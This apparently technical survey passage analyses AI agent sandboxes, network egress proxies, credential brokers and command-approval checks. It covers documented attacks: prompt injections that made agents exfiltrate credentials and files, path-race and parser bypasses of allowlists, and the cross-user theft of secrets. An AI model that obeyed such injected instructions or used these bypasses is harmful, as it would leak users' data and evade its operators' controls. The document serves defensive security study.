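In the one data-theft attack that worked on all four agents, one user tells the agent a secret, and another user then asks for it. Nothing has to escape from a sandbox, because the agent already has the secret when the second user asks. None of the four agents fully isolates one user's session from another's.

By default, OpenClaw creates one container per agent, so everyone who talks to that agent shares a workspace. An operator can choose one container per session instead, which separates the files. But the default tool list for sandboxed sessions includes tools that list conversations and retrieve their history. Conversation records can therefore expose a secret even when the files are separate, so they need their own limits.

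OpenClaw's *Release notes* warn that these limits are now looser unless the operator sets them. Without those settings, agents with conversation tools can read and search other agents' conversations, including other users' transcripts. The notes tell operators to use separate gateways for users who don't trust each other. This advice fits the project's assumption of one trusted operator per gateway, so the test result does not contradict OpenClaw's stated design.

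### Telling a sandbox from a cautious model

To see how much their results depended on the model, Pirch and colleagues repeated the attacks on OpenClaw and IronClaw with three more models.

| Model | Successes on OpenClaw | Successes on IronClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 16 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 6 |

With GPT-5.5, OpenClaw looks slightly safer than IronClaw because all five attacks in the sandboxing group failed against it, even though its sandbox was off. IronClaw blocked the same four of those attacks with every model, as one would expect of a guarantee, while OpenClaw's results changed whenever the model did. A developer who tests a copy only with a cautious model could easily mistake the model's refusals for a working sandbox.

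The low count for GPT-5.5 is also probably too favourable. To save money, the researchers did little to adapt the attacks to each model, but one IronClaw attack succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro once they reworded it. GPT-5.5 carried out the steps of the cross-user theft on IronClaw but redacted the secret in its reply. Pirch and colleagues think a better-crafted attack could have succeeded.

### Settings that switch isolation off

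The simplest such setting is the main switch. OpenClaw's documentation has described the sandbox as optional throughout 2026:

- **January:** OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, says sandboxing is optional and that tools run on the host when it is off.
- **June:** the documentation shipped with OpenClaw 2026.6.9 says it is off by default.
- **July and September:** OpenClaw's sandboxing guide and its configuration reference both give "off" as the default.

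Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026) disagree. In *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, they write that since version 2026.3.31, commands with no explicit configuration run in the sandbox automatically if a "runtime environment" is present. Pirch and colleagues tested a later version, 2026.4.15, and describe it as unsandboxed by default. Both accounts could be true if the machine Pirch and colleagues tested had no such runtime. Zheng and colleagues may also be describing a separate setting, which controls where commands run once someone has set up a sandbox. Given the later documentation, it's safest to assume that an installation has no sandbox until someone has checked.

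Even when the sandbox is on, other settings can remove much of its protection. Suwansathit and colleagues examined the code that turned OpenClaw's settings into instructions for Docker and found that it passed them on without validation. A setting could share sensitive host folders with the container, or the channel that controls Docker. A process with access to that channel can start new containers with full access to the host. Other settings could connect the container to the host's network or turn off the kernel's additional restrictions.

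The developers assumed that only a trusted operator would write these settings. But a malicious plugin could change them, and so could an agent session with write access to the configuration. OpenClaw therefore relied on Docker's defaults for isolation and did nothing to stop a setting from overriding them. Of the 470 advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues classified, 39 concern the boundary between container and host, including two of critical severity and 14 of high severity.

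To fix this, OpenClaw's developers added 691 lines of code and removed six. Fixing a copy would also mean mostly adding code, because the validation is missing. Under ordinary settings, a fork from before the fix still starts a container and hides the home folder. The flaw appears only when someone changes the settings, so a test that tries one forbidden file read under ordinary settings would pass.

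The original fix was a list of forbidden folders, with a check for parent folders that contain them. By July 2026, according to its guide, OpenClaw also blocked common credential folders in the user's home directory, resolved links before comparing paths, and by default refused to share any folder outside approved locations. It also blocked the host's network and, since version 2026.2.24, had by default blocked containers from joining another container's network.

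Operators can override some of these rules with settings whose names begin with "dangerously", and an "elevated" mode runs approved commands outside the sandbox. These exceptions are useful, but a copied configuration file may include one that somebody switched on months ago for a single task.

A strict policy can also fail because one route into the system doesn't apply it. Snyk's *Escaping the Agent* (2026) describes a web endpoint through which programs with valid gateway credentials could call OpenClaw's tools. The endpoint combined five sets of rules, including those for the agent and the chat group, but left out the sandbox's rules. A sandboxed session could therefore use tools that the sandbox policy denied, if the other rules allowed them. Snyk submitted a fix that adds the sandbox's rules. A developer who adds another endpoint to a copy could recreate the same gap without changing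 the sandbox.

Fixes don't always last, either. OpenClaw can run the Chromium browser in a separate container, and Chromium normally confines web pages in a sandbox. NVD's *CVE-2026-32046* (2026), an entry in the US vulnerability database, reports that OpenClaw disabled this sandbox in versions before 2026.2.21 and classifies the weakness as an insecure default. In July, the documentation described disabling the sandbox as an option. By September, the configuration reference said that OpenClaw always disables it in this container, with no way to change that, because containers lack kernel features the sandbox needs.

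That constraint is real, and the outer container still separates the browser from the host, but it is now the only barrier between them. A malicious web page that exploits a bug in Chromium has one fewer barrier between it and everything else in the browser's container.

### The gap between checking a path and using it

Snyk also found a flaw in OpenClaw's path check. At the time, the container confined shell commands, but the file tools ran on the host, even in sandboxed sessions. The host code checked that a file's path was inside the workspace and contained no symbolic links, then opened the file in a separate operation.

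The file system can change between those two operations. A process in the container can replace an approved file with a link to somewhere else, and the host code then follows the link with the user's full rights. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. It let a sandboxed session read or overwrite arbitrary files on the host, even if the operator had given the session no access to the real workspace. The same flaw affected the tools that apply patches and load images.

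Snyk's attack succeeded about 25% of the time, and an attacker who can run code in the container can usually try again. Ten independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94

so F has to count as false.

Adding more checks shortens the gap but doesn't close it, as long as the code checks a name and later opens whatever has that name. Snyk's preferred solution is to open the workspace folder first, then open each part of the path relative to the folder already open, refusing any links. An open folder stays the same folder even if someone renames it. Node.js, the platform OpenClaw runs on, doesn't offer that operation, so the fix moved the file tools into the container. An attacker can still swap the file for a link, but the kernel now follows the link within the container's file tree, where the host's files don't exist.

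The fix shows how a path check and a container can depend on each other. In the old version, the container made the attack possible by letting the attacker run code that could change the workspace while the host was checking it. A copy with the same path check but no way to run code would have been less exposed.

The same class of flaw soon turned up elsewhere in OpenClaw. OpenShell, an alternative to Docker for running OpenClaw's sandbox, has its own code for moving files across the boundary. Cyera's *Four New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* (May 2026) reports that this code also checked paths in one step and used them in another. One flaw, rated 7.7 out of 10 for severity, allowed reads outside the permitted folder. The other, rated 9.6, allowed writes there, which could plant a program or change the agent's configuration.

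Cyera reported both on April 22, and the maintainers merged fixes the next day. This time they kept an open handle to the file and verified its true location. If the code opens the file before verifying it and then uses only that handle, pointing the name at a different file later has no effect.

Snyk had published its report less than two months earlier, so repairing one sandbox had not protected the other, even within a single project. Developers who rewrite OpenClaw in another language are even less likely to inherit the repair. Their new language may offer better file operations, but these help only if the developers know to use them. According to ClawBeat's summary of the Trail of Bits audit, recurring problems still included differences between what the code had checked and what it later acted on. Version 2026.8.1 contains the repairs.

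### Helpers outside the container

An agent in a container still has to send messages and attachments, so a program outside usually collects its output and delivers it. That program has access the container lacks. If it acts on the container's output without checking it, an attacker inside the container can use that access without breaking out.

NanoClaw, another OpenClaw-style agent, had this problem. Its container writes outgoing messages and the names of any attached files to an outbox, and a process on the host picks them up. According to *CVE-2026-7875* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the host process did not restrict those names to files in the outbox, so a prompt-injected agent could make it read other files on the host. In some cases, the agent could also make the process delete folders outside the outbox when it cleaned up after delivery.

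The flaw affects versions 1.2.0 and earlier, and INCIBE gives it a severity of 9.3 out of 10. The entry lists no fixed version, so someone who maintains a fork can't tell from it which release to copy and would have to check how their own version handles the names.

A test that only runs commands inside the container would miss this flaw. The container's boundary works, so each forbidden read from inside fails, but the host process then reads the file instead. Pirch and colleagues apply the established term "confused deputy" to a similar problem with tools. A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

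F is therefore true only if it covers every program that acts on the container's output. A safer outbox could treat each file name as untrusted, or have a process inside the container open the attachment and pass only its contents to the host. The second design resembles OpenClaw's repair of its file tools. Both work because the process that opens the file has no access to the host's secrets.

Files can also carry an attack from the sandbox to the host. In OpenShell's default mode, OpenClaw copies the workspace into the sandbox before each command and copies the changes back afterwards. An injected command can't access the host directly, but it can alter a build script in the workspace. If the user later runs that script in an ordinary terminal, it runs outside the sandbox with the user's full rights.

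## Network limits and the isolation of credentials

Egress control, the N in the earlier formulas, limits where an injected command can send what it has read. Some secrets need another kind of protection because the agent has to use them. For example, an agent that publishes code on GitHub needs an access token, so it can't publish if the sandbox hides the token. A credential broker solves this by holding the token outside the sandbox and adding it to the agent's requests as they leave.

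### How egress control works

Suppose an injected command tries to send a tax record to an attacker's server. In Claude Code's shell sandbox, according to Anthropic, the following happens:

1. The operating system gives the command no direct route to the network. On Linux, the command runs in a network namespace with no outside connection. On macOS, the system's sandbox framework blocks connections other than the one to a proxy.
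2. Claude Code runs that proxy outside the sandbox and sets environment variables that direct programs to use it.
3. The proxy compares the requested host name with a list of permitted domains. The attacker's server isn't on the list, so the proxy refuses the connection or holds it until someone approves it, depending on the settings.
4. If the name is on the list, the proxy looks up its address and refuses names that lead only to local addresses. Otherwise, a permitted name could lead to a private service on the user's own machine.

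The proxy depends on the block in step 1, because some programs ignore the environment variables. According to Anthropic, the built-in `fetch` function in Node.js ignores them by default. Inside the sandbox, such a program fails to connect. If a copy sets the variables but leaves the direct route open, an attacker can bypass the proxy by using a program that ignores them.

OpenShell, the NVIDIA software that provides NemoClaw's sandbox, closes the direct route differently on each platform. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* explains that Docker containers get no networking and virtual machines get no network device. On Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, OpenShell relies on network rules, which have no effect unless the operator supplies a networking component that enforces them.

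OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has separate settings for network access and the proxy. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says commands have no network access by default. If the user turns on access without the proxy, commands can connect to anything. A developer who copies the line that enables the network but not the one that enables the proxy therefore loses N completely.

Even a complete design has weak points. Claude Code's proxy doesn't normally decrypt traffic, so it relies on the host name that the program supplies. Anthropic warns that a program may be able to name a permitted host and reach a different one, a technique called domain fronting. A proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic gives a stronger guarantee.

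An attacker who controls a domain can also return a harmless address when the proxy checks the name and an internal address when the connection opens. OpenAI says Codex's check reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Snyk found the same kind of gap between checking and using in OpenClaw's file tools.

### How a credential broker works

Claude Code can act as a broker for its shell commands. Before a command starts, Claude Code replaces the GitHub token in the command's environment with a placeholder. When the command sends a request to GitHub with the placeholder, the proxy checks the destination, swaps in the real token and forwards the request. If an injection makes the command print its environment variables, the attacker gets only the placeholder.

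The proxy has to decrypt the request to find the placeholder. If a copy leaves out the decryption, GitHub receives the placeholder and rejects the login, but nothing is exposed. A mistake in masking a token inside a larger file is harder to notice. The user can supply a pattern that locates the token, but if the pattern matches nothing, the default on Linux is to skip the masking, and commands can then read the real file.

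A broker can also check what a request does. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes such a broker for the hosted version of Claude Code. Inside the sandbox, Git, the program that manages versions of the code, has only a limited credential. When the agent uploads code, a proxy outside the sandbox checks the credential and confirms that the code is going to the permitted branch. The proxy attaches the real GitHub token only if both checks pass.

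The cloud version of Codex makes the secrets that users configure available while a setup phase installs software, then removes them before the agent starts. This doesn't require a broker and is easier to copy than a proxy, but it doesn't help an agent that needs a secret later.

Some credentials may have to stay inside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, a guide for developers who run agents in their own environments, says that agent-generated code can read the key that connects the environment to OpenAI. OpenAI limits the possible damage by making the key work only for that connection.

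A broker hides a token's value but still lets the agent use it, so the broker will also attach the token to requests that an injected command sends to GitHub. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* warns that an agent can delete repositories if the network policy permits deletion requests to GitHub. Still, the attacker has to act through the agent, whereas a stolen token works from any computer until someone revokes it.

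### What each protects without the other

Let B be true if the agent's tools can't read a token's value and the broker sends the token only to the service it is for. To steal a token that the agent uses, an attacker must read it and send it out, so the property "no attacker obtains the token" has the formula **T and (B or N)**. The file sandbox isn't in the formula because, without a broker, the token has to be somewhere the agent's tools can read it.

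NemoClaw's "Personal" tier keeps the controls on managed credentials but removes most network limits. Every program in the sandbox can connect to almost any address on the two standard web ports. NVIDIA warns that the agent can then send any data in the sandbox to an arbitrary service without another approval prompt.

| What the user wants to prevent | Egress control without a broker | Broker without egress control |
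|---|---|---|
| Theft of a token's value | Works unless an attacker can read what reaches a permitted domain | Works |
| Misuse of the token through the agent | Misuse at permitted services remains possible | Misuse at the token's own service remains possible |
| Workspace files leaving | Files can go only to permitted domains | Files can go anywhere |
| Download of further attack code | Code can come only from permitted domains | Code can come from anywhere |

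The two protections may also share a setting. In Claude Code, the user can name the hosts that may receive each masked token. If the user names none, the proxy adds the real token to matching requests to every host on the general list of permitted domains. A domain added to that list for an unrelated reason can then receive the token.

The broker also depends on T. If the agent could edit the broker's list of hosts, it could add the attacker's server, and the broker would send the real token there. Claude Code therefore ignores masking entries in a repository's own settings files.

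### Why file and network isolation need each other

Anthropic has argued since October 2025 that a sandbox needs both file and network isolation. Without network limits, a compromised agent can send out files such as SSH keys, which give access to other machines. Without file limits, the agent can escape the sandbox and gain network access.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives an example of the first problem. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine instructions. One step told Claude to read a file of cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so defences that detect departures from the user's wishes had nothing to flag. Either hiding the file or blocking the connection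 would have stopped the theft.

The second problem arises when file isolation is off but the network limits remain on. Claude Code has a setting that allows this, and Anthropic describes the two layers as independent. But an injected command that can't reach the attacker's server can still edit Claude Code's settings file, or a script that the user's terminal runs at startup. A later command may then be able to reach the server, because it runs under the altered settings or outside the sandbox. An administrator can lock the list of domains, but Anthropic notes that the lock applies only to commands inside the sandbox.

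With F split into two letters, R means that tools can't read files outside the workspace, and W that they can't change them. The secrets formula becomes **T and (R or N)**. In Claude Code, T depends on W, because some of the settings lie outside the workspace. Replacing T with W gives a condition that has to hold, though it may not be sufficient:

**W and (R or N)**

By default, Claude Code's sandbox restricts writing but lets commands read almost the whole computer, including credential files. R is therefore false, and the condition reduces to "W and N". This matches Anthropic's argument that, with these defaults, losing either layer exposes the secrets. A copy that uses a container to hide the home folder makes R true, so it doesn't need N to protect those secrets.

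W also isn't enough for T if some settings are inside the workspace, where the agent is supposed to write. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to its own settings files there, and to files that could run code later, such as Git hooks. Codex keeps three folders in the workspace read-only for similar reasons. A fork that renames its settings folder has to update the list of protected paths, or the sandbox will protect the old folder instead of the new one.

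Local sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate, can bypass both file and network limits. For example, a command that can reach Docker's control socket effectively has access to the host. On Linux, Claude Code needs an extra filter to block such sockets, and Anthropic lists that filter as optional. A copy can therefore pass tests of file and web access while this route is still open.

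### What network isolation prevented and what it cost

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding agents with and without network isolation, all using GLM-5.2. It measured attack success as the share of checks that found an effect the attacker wanted, and utility as the pass rate of checks on the legitimate work.

| Agent | Attack success, network open | Attack success, isolated | Utility, network open | Utility, isolated |
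|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 100% | 0% | 99.1% | 66.4% |
| Claude Code | 100% | 0% | 93.6% | 65.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 25% | 0% | 87.3% | 66.4% |
| gptme | 17.5% | 5% | 80.0% | 67.3% |
| Qwen Code | 50% | 0% | 95.5% | 65.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 50% | 0% | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| **All six** | **57.1%** | **0.8%** | **90.9%** | **66.4%** |

With the network open, attack success ranged from 17.5% to 100%. With isolation on, only two of the 240 attack checks were positive, both in gptme. The agents behaved very differently without the network limit, so their similar results under it suggest that the limit stopped the attacks.

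Utility fell by 24.5 percentage points, almost entirely on steps that needed the network. Of the 180 checks that required a network connection, the number passed fell from 163 to two. Of the 480 checks on local work, it fell from 437 to 436.

One task shows why isolation reduced both attacks and utility. The agent had to install software from a package registry, a public store of code, and the installation also triggered a connection that sent data to the attacker. With isolation on, Claude Code couldn't reach the registry, so the installation failed and the malicious connection never happened. In ten trials with each setting, attack success on this task fell from 100% to zero and utility fell from 96% to 76%.

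The 24.5-point loss came from blocking nearly all the access that these tasks needed. An operator could recover much of that loss by permitting a few domains, such as the registry. But the installation would then run again, and the user's data would be safe only if the attacker had no way to receive it through a permitted domain.

### Why a permitted domain is still an exit

An attacker may have an account at a permitted domain. Anthropic learned of such a case from an outside report about Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so their address was permitted. A malicious file in the workspace contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's files to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to a permitted address.

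Anthropic concluded that permitting a domain grants the agent every function the domain offers. It added a proxy that accepts requests to Anthropic only if they carry the session's token, and so rejects requests that use an attacker's key. This works because the user's account and the attacker's account are separate. Such a check would help less with a service where the user's own account can publish to everyone, such as a public code repository.

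*Thinking Outside The Box* (Pearl, 2026) reports similar leaks from NemoClaw. Pearl, a researcher at the security company Lasso, had the agent install malicious software that sent private data from the sandbox to outside accounts through a code-hosting service and a chat service. The network policy allowed every connection. The software could access any file the agent could, including a configuration file containing the agent's credentials.

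NVIDIA replied that the attacks were outside the scope of its vulnerability programme and that NemoClaw uses the sandbox "to limit the impact of prompt injection scenarios". Pearl disagrees, because the sandbox did not limit the impact of these attacks. The disagreement is partly about which property the sandbox should guarantee. Pearl reports no access to the host's files, so the attacks don't contradict the claim that the sandbox protects the host, but they show that it did not keep its own contents confidential.

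Pearl tested an early version and first had to change four things, including installing one program and allowing another to use the chat service. The attacks relied on these changes, so the results apply to agents connected to such services, as many users would want, but not to every fresh installation. NVIDIA accepts the general point in its current documentation: "Each allowed endpoint is a potential data exfiltration path." The documentation also describes brokers that keep the keys for model services outside the sandbox. With such a broker, an attacker could still use the same route to send out workspace files, but not those keys.

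Operators can use OpenShell to restrict access to a domain to particular programs, request types and server paths. A rule that allows only read requests to a documentation site blocks ordinary uploads. However, a read request can carry data in its web address, so the rule is safe only if the attacker can't see which addresses the agent requests. The rules also have an enforcement setting, which by default logs violating requests but still forwards them. A copied policy file that keeps this default can look strict but block none of those requests.

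In an interview for BD TechTalks' *How prompt injection broke Nvidia's sandboxed OpenClaw agent*, Pearl argues that a domain list can't show whether the data fits the user's task. Pearl proposes tracking which sensitive files the agent has read and blocking data derived from them if the destination is unfamiliar. In unclear cases, a second model would compare the outgoing data with the user's request. That comparison could catch leaks that a domain list permits, but it couldn't guarantee this because it would depend on a model's judgement. The article reports no measurements of how well it works, and Lasso sells security products for AI systems.

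### Filtering the browser but not the shell

A lightweight copy may put its domain list in the browser tool and leave the shell unrestricted. This is easy to build, because the tool can check each address before opening it. But an injected instruction can make the agent send the data through the shell, so N is false even if the browser's filter works perfectly.

| Information | With the browser filter alone | What would keep it confidential |
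|---|---|---|
| Secrets in outside files | Can leave through the shell | A file sandbox that covers every tool, or egress control that does |
| Workspace files | Can leave through the shell | Egress control on every tool |
| Conversation and memory | Can leave, because the model can write the text into a command | Egress control on every tool |
| Tokens that shell commands use | Can leave through the shell | A broker, or egress control on every tool |

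So the filter by itself preserves none of these confidentiality properties. It does ensure that the browser tool opens only listed sites, which reduces the places where the agent might encounter an injection. If the copy also has a file sandbox around the shell, secrets in files outside the sandbox stay confidential. If it has a broker that releases each token only to the service it is for, the token values stay confidential too. The sandbox and the broker also need protected settings.

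Claude Code has the opposite gap. Its sandbox's domain list covers shell commands but not the built-in tool that fetches web pages, which follows separate permission rules. To cover everything, Anthropic suggests running the whole program inside a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox software. A useful test of any copy is to request the same forbidden address through the browser tool, a shell command and a script that ignores the proxy variables, since only the script shows whether connections that bypass the proxy are blocked.

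A browser filter might be enough for an agent with no shell, plugins or other way to run code, but messaging tools can also send data out. In the comparison of four agents described earlier, NemoClaw blocked requests to arbitrary web addresses but still sent a message to an outside account.

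## Command permissions, approvals and allowlists

A permission check determines whether a command runs at all, while sandboxes and network limits restrict what it can do once it is running. The check is easy to copy because it needs only code that reads the command, not a container or proxy. In an agent without a sandbox, such as OpenClaw with its default settings, it may be the only barrier between an injected command and the user's files.

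### From proposed command to running program

Suppose an injected instruction makes the model propose a shell command that deletes a folder. A typical permission check then works like this:

1. The harness parses the command, which arrives as a piece of text. It splits the text into programs and their arguments, because one line can start several programs.
2. It compares each program with its rules. An allowlist names the programs that may run. A denylist names those that may not, and lets everything else through.
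3. The rules give one of three answers: allow, refuse or ask. If the answer is "ask", an approval gate shows the command to a person or a reviewing model.
4. If the answer is "allow", or the reviewer agrees, the harness hands the original text to the shell. The shell parses it again and starts the programs.

The harness applies the rules to its own reading of the command in step 1, but the shell's reading in step 4 determines what happens. The check therefore guarantees something only if the two readings agree. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) examined eight coding agents, including Codex, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, and all eight read commands twice in this way.

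### Two OpenClaw cases

Suwansathit and colleagues classified 470 OpenClaw advisories, 77 of which concern the command check. They trace this group to one assumption, that the text of a command shows which program will run. Researchers found many unrelated ways to violate that assumption, such as splitting a command across lines or abbreviating an option that the check matched only by its full name.

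A wrapper is a program whose job is to start another program, for example with different settings. If the allowlist contains a wrapper and the system checks only the wrapper's name, the wrapper can start a program that isn't on the list. OpenClaw had this flaw in versions before 2026.2.22, according to GCVE's vulnerability record *CVE-2026-27566* (2026), which gives two severity scores, 7.1 and 8.8 out of 10.

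The next release, 2026.2.23, repaired a related flaw more thoroughly. According to OSV's *GHSA 796m 2973 wc5q*, OpenClaw now plans a command, checks the plan, and builds the command it runs from that plan. If the analysis fails, it refuses to run the command. A fork that took only the earlier fix would recognise more wrappers but could still run a different command from the one it checked.

The other case involves environment variables. A shell replaces a variable's name with its value before running a command, so the program may receive different text from what the harness checked. OpenClaw had a short list of "safe" programs that were supposed to process only piped input and never open files. According to GitLab's *GHSA-xvhf-x56f-2hpp* (2026), OpenClaw checked the text before the shell expanded variables and wildcards. The expanded text could name files, so these programs could read any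 file without approval.

Two months later, in April, Cyera found a similar gap in how OpenClaw handled blocks of text passed to a command as input. The check blocked several risky patterns but missed simple variables, so an approved command could return the agent's API keys. The flaw exposes data but doesn't let the attacker run other programs. A credential broker would limit what it exposes.

Moving an agent to another operating system can create the same kind of gap. According to GitLab's advisory database, OpenClaw passed commands to the Windows command interpreter, but its check did not account for how that interpreter treats special characters, so an approved command line could start additional commands.

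### Where approval and execution diverge

Li counted 171 public advisories about bypassed command approval between July 2025 and October 2026, of which 113 were in OpenClaw and 58 were across ten mainstream coding agents. Raw counts can be misleading, so Li also ran each test command through a vendor's unmodified checker and, separately, in Bash inside an isolated container, recording which programs started and which files changed. A checker failed a test if it allowed a command that did something the policy prohibited.

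Some failures came from parsing. Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI both use a public parser called tree-sitter-bash, which has a defect that can hide a second command inside the arguments of the first. When this happens, rules that explicitly forbid the second command do not block it. Any copy that uses the same parser may have the same defect, even if its developers wrote the rest of the check themselves.

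Other failures happened even though the checker and the shell agreed on which program would run. Many programs for inspecting files can also write files or start other programs when given certain arguments. For example, one standard tool for removing repeated lines writes its output to a second file if the command names one. Li built 55 harmful cases entirely from programs on a read-only allowlist. Every checker allowed some of them, from nine in Continue to 47 in Qwen Code. Mistral Vibe allowed 20 of the cases despite having hand-written rules for 15 programs.

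The failure in Codex matters most for copying because it involves two protections that each work alone. In read-only mode, Codex's operating-system sandbox prevented lasting file changes in all 55 cases. But when a command matched one of the user's allow rules, Codex ran it without the sandbox. With a set of rules for inspection programs, 39 of the 55 harmful commands matched and ran unsandboxed. In the earlier formulas, F becomes false for every command on the list. A developer who copies both the sandbox and the allowlist therefore has less protection than one who copies only the sandbox.

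Li also ran the complete products with two models. When the user had configured restrictions, the forbidden effect occurred in 32 of 33 trials with GPT-5.6 Luna and 24 of 33 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In six of DeepSeek's nine remaining trials, the model made no shell call, so there was no command to block. The results show that the products fail to block the test commands, but not how often a real injection would produce them, because the prompts asked for the commands directly.

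### Reading the command once

Li proposes a replacement check called ShellPlan. It parses the command once into a plan, compares the programs and their arguments with a list of permitted forms, and starts the approved programs itself. It passes no text to a shell, so the command is not parsed again. Under read-only policies, ShellPlan allowed none of 4,174 harmful test commands.

The design needs both the single reading and the rules for arguments. An early prototype with only the single reading allowed 32 of the 55 harmful cases built from inspection programs. A copy that adopts only the new parser would have a similar weakness.

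ShellPlan also blocks some legitimate work. In a test with ten models and no person available to approve anything, ShellPlan reduced successful attacks from 62 of 90 runs to none, but the number of legitimate tasks completed also fell, from 93 of 100 to 74. Most of that drop came from four smaller models, which completed 18 of 40 tasks instead of 33. The six frontier models completed 56 of 60 instead of all 60, often by rewriting a rejected command.

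The share of read-only steps that ShellPlan allows also depends on how an agent writes its commands. ShellPlan allowed 343 of 456 read-only steps in recorded sessions from one set of coding agents. It allowed none of 108 in sessions from another agent, OpenHands, because that agent started every command by changing folder, which ShellPlan does not support.

### Interpreters and build tools

If an allowlist includes an interpreter such as Python, the agent can delete files, open network connections and start other programs, even if the list omits the usual commands for doing so. Checking Python's name or its ordinary options doesn't prevent this, because Python runs whatever code it receives.

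Build tools and test runners create the same problem in two steps. The agent edits a project file and then runs the project's tests, both of which it has permission to do, and the test runner executes the edited file. Li excludes such tools from ShellPlan's guarantee. Under a policy for real coding sessions that permitted a Python test runner, ShellPlan allowed 398 commands. Of these, 44 had effects beyond the read-only standard, and all 44 were runs of that test runner.

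Developers can narrow the gap. OpenClaw's *exec approvals advanced* recommends a stricter setting for users who put an interpreter on the allowlist, so that code written directly into a command still needs explicit approval. For approved scripts, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes tying the approval to one file and refusing if the harness can't identify exactly one. It calls this "intentionally best-effort", because an interpreter can load further code in ways the harness doesn't model.

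When a user clicks "always allow" for a command that starts with a common wrapper, OpenClaw saves the approval for the program inside, not for the wrapper. If it can't identify that program, it saves nothing. A copy that saves the first word of the command would permanently approve the wrapper, and with it every program the wrapper can start.

### Switching mechanisms on and off

Zhu and colleagues measured what permission settings do during whole tasks. Their benchmark, which also produced the network results above, has 23 coding tasks in six programming languages. The attacks leave each task's legitimate instruction unchanged and appear in surrounding material, such as project documents, tool descriptions or database records. They usually present a harmful action as a necessary step of the work. In one task, maintenance notes say that the agent must empty a job queue before its repair can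 take effect.

The same six agents attempted the tasks, again using GLM-5.2. The researchers ran ten trials in fresh containers for each combination of task, agent and setting, or 2,500 trials in total. They judged the results from files, databases and the records of receiving servers, not from what the agent reported. The mechanisms came from their survey of 40 agents. Where a product allowed it, they switched one mechanism on and off and kept the other settings fixed.

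| Mechanism | Agents compared | Attack success, off | Attack success, on | Utility, off | Utility, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 6 | 29.2% | 95.6% | 77.1% | 95.4% |
| Command allowlist | 6 | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| Command denylist | 4 | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| Path restriction | 4 | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| Permissions for external tools | 6 | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
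| Read-only mode | 6 | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| Project trust | 5 | 75.3% | 40.3% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Prompt-injection filter | 1 | 26.7% | 23.3% | 85.0% | 83.1% |

*The network results above cover the ninth mechanism, network isolation.*

Automatic approval is the only row where "on" means less protection. Each mechanism had its own two to four tasks, so the table can't show which mechanism is best.

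Only ten of 120 attack checks succeeded without read-only mode, so it had little to prevent, and it stopped the agents from saving the changes that the tasks required. "Project trust" controls whether an agent loads the settings and instructions that come with a repository. It lowered utility only for Gemini CLI, which refused to start in an untrusted project. The other four agents kept 100% utility, and attack success against them fell from 75.8% to 50.4%.

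**Automatic approval.** With automatic approval off, the agents' permission requests went to a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, and not to a person. The same model did the work in every agent and the same model reviewed the requests, yet the results differed enormously:

| Agent | Attack success with review | Attack success with automatic approval | Utility with review | Utility with automatic approval |
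|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Code | 0% | 90.0% | 50.0% | 94.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1.7% | 86.7% | 60.8% | 93.1% |
| Gemini CLI | 3.3% | 100% | 94.6% | 96.9% |
| Claude Code | 43.3% | 100% | 94.6% | 93.8% |
| gptme | 45.0% | 100% | 66.9% | 97.7% |
| Codex CLI | 81.7% | 96.7% | 95.4% | 96.2% |

In Gemini CLI, review by a model stopped nearly every attack and lowered utility by 2.3 points. In Qwen Code it stopped every attack but lowered utility by 44.6 points, and in Codex it stopped few attacks. The results may differ because the agents send different actions for review or describe them differently, but the data don't separate these causes. The presence of an approval gate in a copy is therefore weak evidence that the gate works well. Human reviewers might do better or worse than the model, since they may know more about the task but may also click "approve" without reading.

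Allowlists cut attack success by 48.1 points. They reduced utility by only 1.5 points because the agents could do most of the legitimate work with permitted commands. The benefit varied by agent and by task. With the allowlist on, attacks succeeded in 18.3% of checks in Qwen Code, 23.3% in Claude Code and 95% in gptme. Across the six agents, attack success fell to 28% on a task about displaying tables, but only to 72% on one about parsing command-line options.

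Denylists cut attack success by 40.4 points and raised utility by 5.2. Without the denylist, some agents copied a secret signing key into a report the user had asked for, which spoiled the report. Preventing this accounts for 15 of the 29 additional utility checks that passed.

The average for denylists comes from four agents, because Codex and gptme have denylists that the researchers couldn't switch off. It also combines two tasks. No attack succeeded on the first, even without a denylist, while on the second the denylist cut attack success from 83% to 2.5%. gptme's built-in denylist let 80% of attack checks succeed on the second task, so what a denylist contains matters more than whether an agent has one.

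The same attacks were also used with each mechanism on and off, and nobody rewrote them to get around a list. Denylists did much worse against Li's commands, many of which use unusual syntax to evade checks. Six of the eight checkers allowed more of 968 harmful commands with a broad allowlist plus deny rules than with a read-only allowlist. In Qwen Code, the share allowed rose from 43.3% to 87.0%. Part of this increase is by design, because Li judged both sets of rules by the read-only standard and the broader set is meant to permit more.

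### Other routes to the same operation

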